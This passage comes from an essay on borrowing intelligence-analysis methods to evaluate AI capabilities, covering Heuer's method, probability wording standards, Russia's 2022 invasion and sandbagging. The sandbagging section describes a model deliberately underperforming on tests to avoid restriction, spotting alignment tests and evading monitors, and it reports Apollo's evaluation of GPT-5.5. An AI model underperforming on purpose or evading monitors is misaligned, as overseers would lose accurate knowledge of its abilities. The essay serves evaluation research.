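The analysts who used the method were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the others and 33 for random numbers. The difference between the two groups could easily be chance, but there was no sign that the method helped. The probabilities analysts gave for the four tribes, which should add up to 100%, added up to 177% on average in the group using the method and 154% in the other group. The method did help analysts recognise which facts were most informative, but this didn't lead to better answers.

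Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the analysts' written work from the same experiment. They found that 80% of the comparison group had drawn up a similar table without being told to, and that most of the trained group had ignored the instruction to count only contradictory evidence. The experiment therefore didn't cleanly compare using a table with not using one.

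Simple arithmetic improved accuracy much more. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across all 50 analysts, which reduced the error by 61%. This is weak evidence for pooling judgements, because averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. The average of random numbers settles near 25% for each tribe, and the correct answers weren't very far from that. Unlike averaging random numbers, averaging the real judgements also put the tribes in a more accurate order.

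Later tests also found no clear benefit from Heuer's method. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates more realistic cases, with vaguely worded evidence and informants of varying reliability. The method didn't make their judgements any more consistent. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020), law students looked harder for evidence of a suspect's innocence than of his guilt whether or not they used the method, so there was little bias for it to correct. They also seem not to have applied the method properly.

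The newest test of Heuer's method is also the most relevant to AI evaluation. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess a child's allegation of abuse. They told each participant that the defence, the prosecution side or the court had hired them. Participants working for the defence gave more weight to evidence against the child's statement than those working for the prosecution side, although their overall ratings of its credibility didn't differ significantly. Heuer's method had no significant effect on the weighting or the ratings.

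The comparison group in that experiment was also told to consider alternative explanations, as German courts require, so the result shows only that the table added little to that instruction. Some other studies have found that the method reduces bias in people without training. Still, a developer shouldn't expect a table to make a hired evaluator impartial. A table may be useful as a record of the argument, so that a critic can see where they disagree.

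### "A serious possibility"

Agencies have better reasons to be careful about the words they use for probability. In 1951 a US estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce it, later recalled that a State Department official had asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

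Ten years later a similar misunderstanding contributed to the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Military planners privately gave the invasion about a 30% chance of success, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in a report that it had "a fair chance". The report's author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

The US standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, tries to prevent this by assigning a range to each phrase. The 2015 version uses these:

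| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in that judgement. Confidence is how well founded the analyst thinks the judgement is, given the evidence, the reasoning and their own knowledge of the subject. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and someone who has just been handed an unfamiliar coin might both put heads at 50%, but the first would have much more confidence in that estimate. The directive bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

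Suppose the outside evaluator in the invented case writes: "There is a serious possibility that the model could significantly assist cyberattacks." An executive can't tell from this how likely it is, what the model would do or what the evaluator's evidence is. Following the directive, the evaluator could write this instead:

> In our harness, the model is likely (about 70%) to succeed in more than half of its attempts on networks like the ten we tested. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because we have read every transcript but used only one harness. The model is unlikely (about 30%) to do as well against companies whose staff watch for intruders. We have low confidence in this judgement, because we have not tested the model against active defenders.

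The first figure comes from the test. If every success rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally plausible before the test, six successes in ten attempts give a probability of about 73% that the true rate is above half. The second figure is the evaluator's judgement. "More than half" describes how often the model succeeds, while "70%" is the chance that this description is correct.

I would keep the numbers in the text even though the directive already defines the phrases. "Unlikely" covers everything from 20% to 45%, so an executive who has decided to add safeguards above 25% couldn't tell from the word alone whether to add them. When researchers rounded 764,448 geopolitical forecasts to broad categories like these, they also consistently lost useful information.

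AI developers often use the phrase "cannot rule out", which isn't in the table. OpenAI and Anthropic have used it to justify extra safeguards, but an outsider can't tell whether they meant a 3% chance or a 60% chance. A developer can keep the phrase as the test for adding safeguards and also publish its best estimate of the probability.

Someone also has to check that analysts follow a writing standard. *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* describes a study by Marcoci and colleagues in which individual raters disagreed a good deal about how well intelligence reports met the US standards. Reliable results required groups of at least three raters. A developer that wants its capability reports checked should probably ask more than one person too.

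### Counting Russia's tanks

In early 2022 US intelligence correctly warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, but it was much less accurate about what would happen next. Russia had more than 150,000 troops near the border and roughly three times as many tanks in service as Ukraine, and many American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. Instead, the Russian attack on the capital stalled, and by early April Russia had withdrawn its troops from the area.

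Russia did have the tanks, but the estimates overstated how well it could use them. Supplies ran short, units coordinated badly, and the air force failed to control the sky. Many soldiers hadn't known they were going to war. Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien, who studied the failure, blamed analysts for putting too much faith in Russia's equipment and military reforms. Analysts also misjudged the Ukrainians. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who led the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators that March that he had doubted their will to fight, and that this had been a bad assessment.

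A high benchmark score, like a large count of tanks, is only partial evidence of performance in practice. It shows that a model can do certain tasks one at a time, but a real job may require many in a row. If an attack has ten steps and a model succeeds at each 90% of the time, it will complete all ten only about 35% of the time. The result also depends on the opponent, and most practice networks have no defenders. The biology studies found a similar gap, with AI helping novices far more at a computer than it measurably did in a laboratory.

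But the parallel can also mislead, because a benchmark score may be too low. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% in a better harness. And if the model in the ten-step attack notices each failure and can retry that step once, its chance of finishing rises from 35% to about 90%, assuming that the attempts are independent. Russia couldn't restart its attack on Kyiv the next morning with the same soldiers and an unsuspecting enemy, but a criminal with an AI model can often do something similar by moving on to another company.

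A bad first performance isn't a permanent limit either. The Russian army adapted, and in 2023 its defences stopped a major Ukrainian offensive. Anyone who had simply changed their estimate of the army from "strong" to "weak" would have been wrong again. People who use a released model also learn from early failures, and they can share what works within hours.

### What changes when the subject is a model

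An evaluator has much better access to a model than a spy has to a target, and can copy the model and run it a thousand times, changing one thing at a time. The Canadian researchers needed more than six years of reports to judge 15 analysts, while an AI team could score its predictions on 200 new tasks within a week. A developer therefore has much less excuse for not knowing how good its evaluators' predictions are.

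An estimate of a model's capabilities can go out of date faster than an estimate of an army's. An army needs months or years to buy equipment and train soldiers, so an intelligence agency can often start from last year's estimate. A model can gain abilities overnight, without being retrained, when somebody gives it a notes file.

Unlike an intelligence agency, a developer also owns the model it is judging and decides whether to sell it. The Canadian analysts had no part in the policy decisions that followed their reports, and American agencies were estimating the strength of another country's army. A developer knows far more about its model than the CIA knew about Soviet missiles, but it has more reason to prefer one answer.

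A developer may well gain from a low estimate, because a high one may force it to delay a release or add safeguards. Armed services often gained from high estimates, as the US Air Force did during the missile gap, because a stronger enemy justified a bigger budget. Neither pattern is reliable, though. The US command in Vietnam wanted a low count of the enemy, and an AI company may want customers and investors to think its model is extraordinarily powerful. Working out who gains from each estimate in each case is safer than assuming that developers always lean one way.

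### Deception and sandbagging

Countries sometimes hide what they can do. In 1995 US satellites spotted India preparing for a nuclear test, and American diplomats used the evidence to press India to stop. India learned how the Americans were watching, partly from what they had shown it. Before its tests in May 1998, India did much of the work at night and put equipment back in its usual place by morning, and the tests took the CIA by surprise.

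A sandbagging model would do something similar. It might do badly on a test because it had worked out that a high score would lead its developer to restrict it, then perform normally once in use. It would only have to give some wrong answers, without hiding equipment or keeping thousands of people quiet.

Apollo Research tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would strategically underperform. According to OpenAI, Apollo gave the model reason to think that high scores might lead the company to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on both versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on another task designed to reveal such underperformance.

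Apollo also read the model's reasoning. In 52% of the samples where the model had a motive to underperform, Apollo found at least moderate signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment. It found no such signs in the comparison samples. The threat may therefore have caused the model to suspect a test.

This weakens the reassuring result, because a model that suspects its honesty is being tested might answer honestly for that reason. The result still has some value. GPT-5.5 answered almost everything correctly, so it must also have done well in nearly all of the 48% of samples without clear signs of suspicion. It may have been suspicious in some of those samples too without showing it in its written reasoning. The test also can't reveal much about other models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which could underperform undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors.

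Evaluators can run checks that the CIA could not in 1998. They can make a test look more like ordinary work, compare the model's answers with and without an incentive to fail, or train a copy on the task to see whether its score jumps suspiciously. But a developer can also repeat the Americans' mistake by publishing its methods for catching sandbagging, because later models may be trained on that text.

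### What to borrow

The most useful habits to take from intelligence work are scoring predictions against what happened and stating likelihood and confidence separately. Both take little effort and apply to models as well as armies. The mistake about Russia's army also holds a lesson for judging models. An executive who sees a benchmark score should ask what else an attacker would need to carry out a real attack.

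Other intelligence practices need changes before they can be applied to models. A confidence level should be reported with the harness and budget used in testing, and the estimate should have an expiry date, or at least a list of changes that would require a new estimate. Analysts who worry about deception usually look for a second source that the adversary doesn't control. For a model, this could be a test it is unlikely to recognise as one, or evidence from its everyday use inside the company. Either would add much more than a second benchmark that looks just as much like a test.

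Some habits of intelligence work don't transfer well to evaluating models. Evaluators have no good reason to adopt Heuer's method as a cure for bias. Cold War analysts often had to guess at Soviet strategy because they couldn't count the missiles, but a developer that can run a test has little excuse for arguing about what a model can probably do. The exception is a model that may be hiding its abilities. More of the same tests won't settle whether it is, and evaluators may have to reason from indirect evidence, much as intelligence analysts do.
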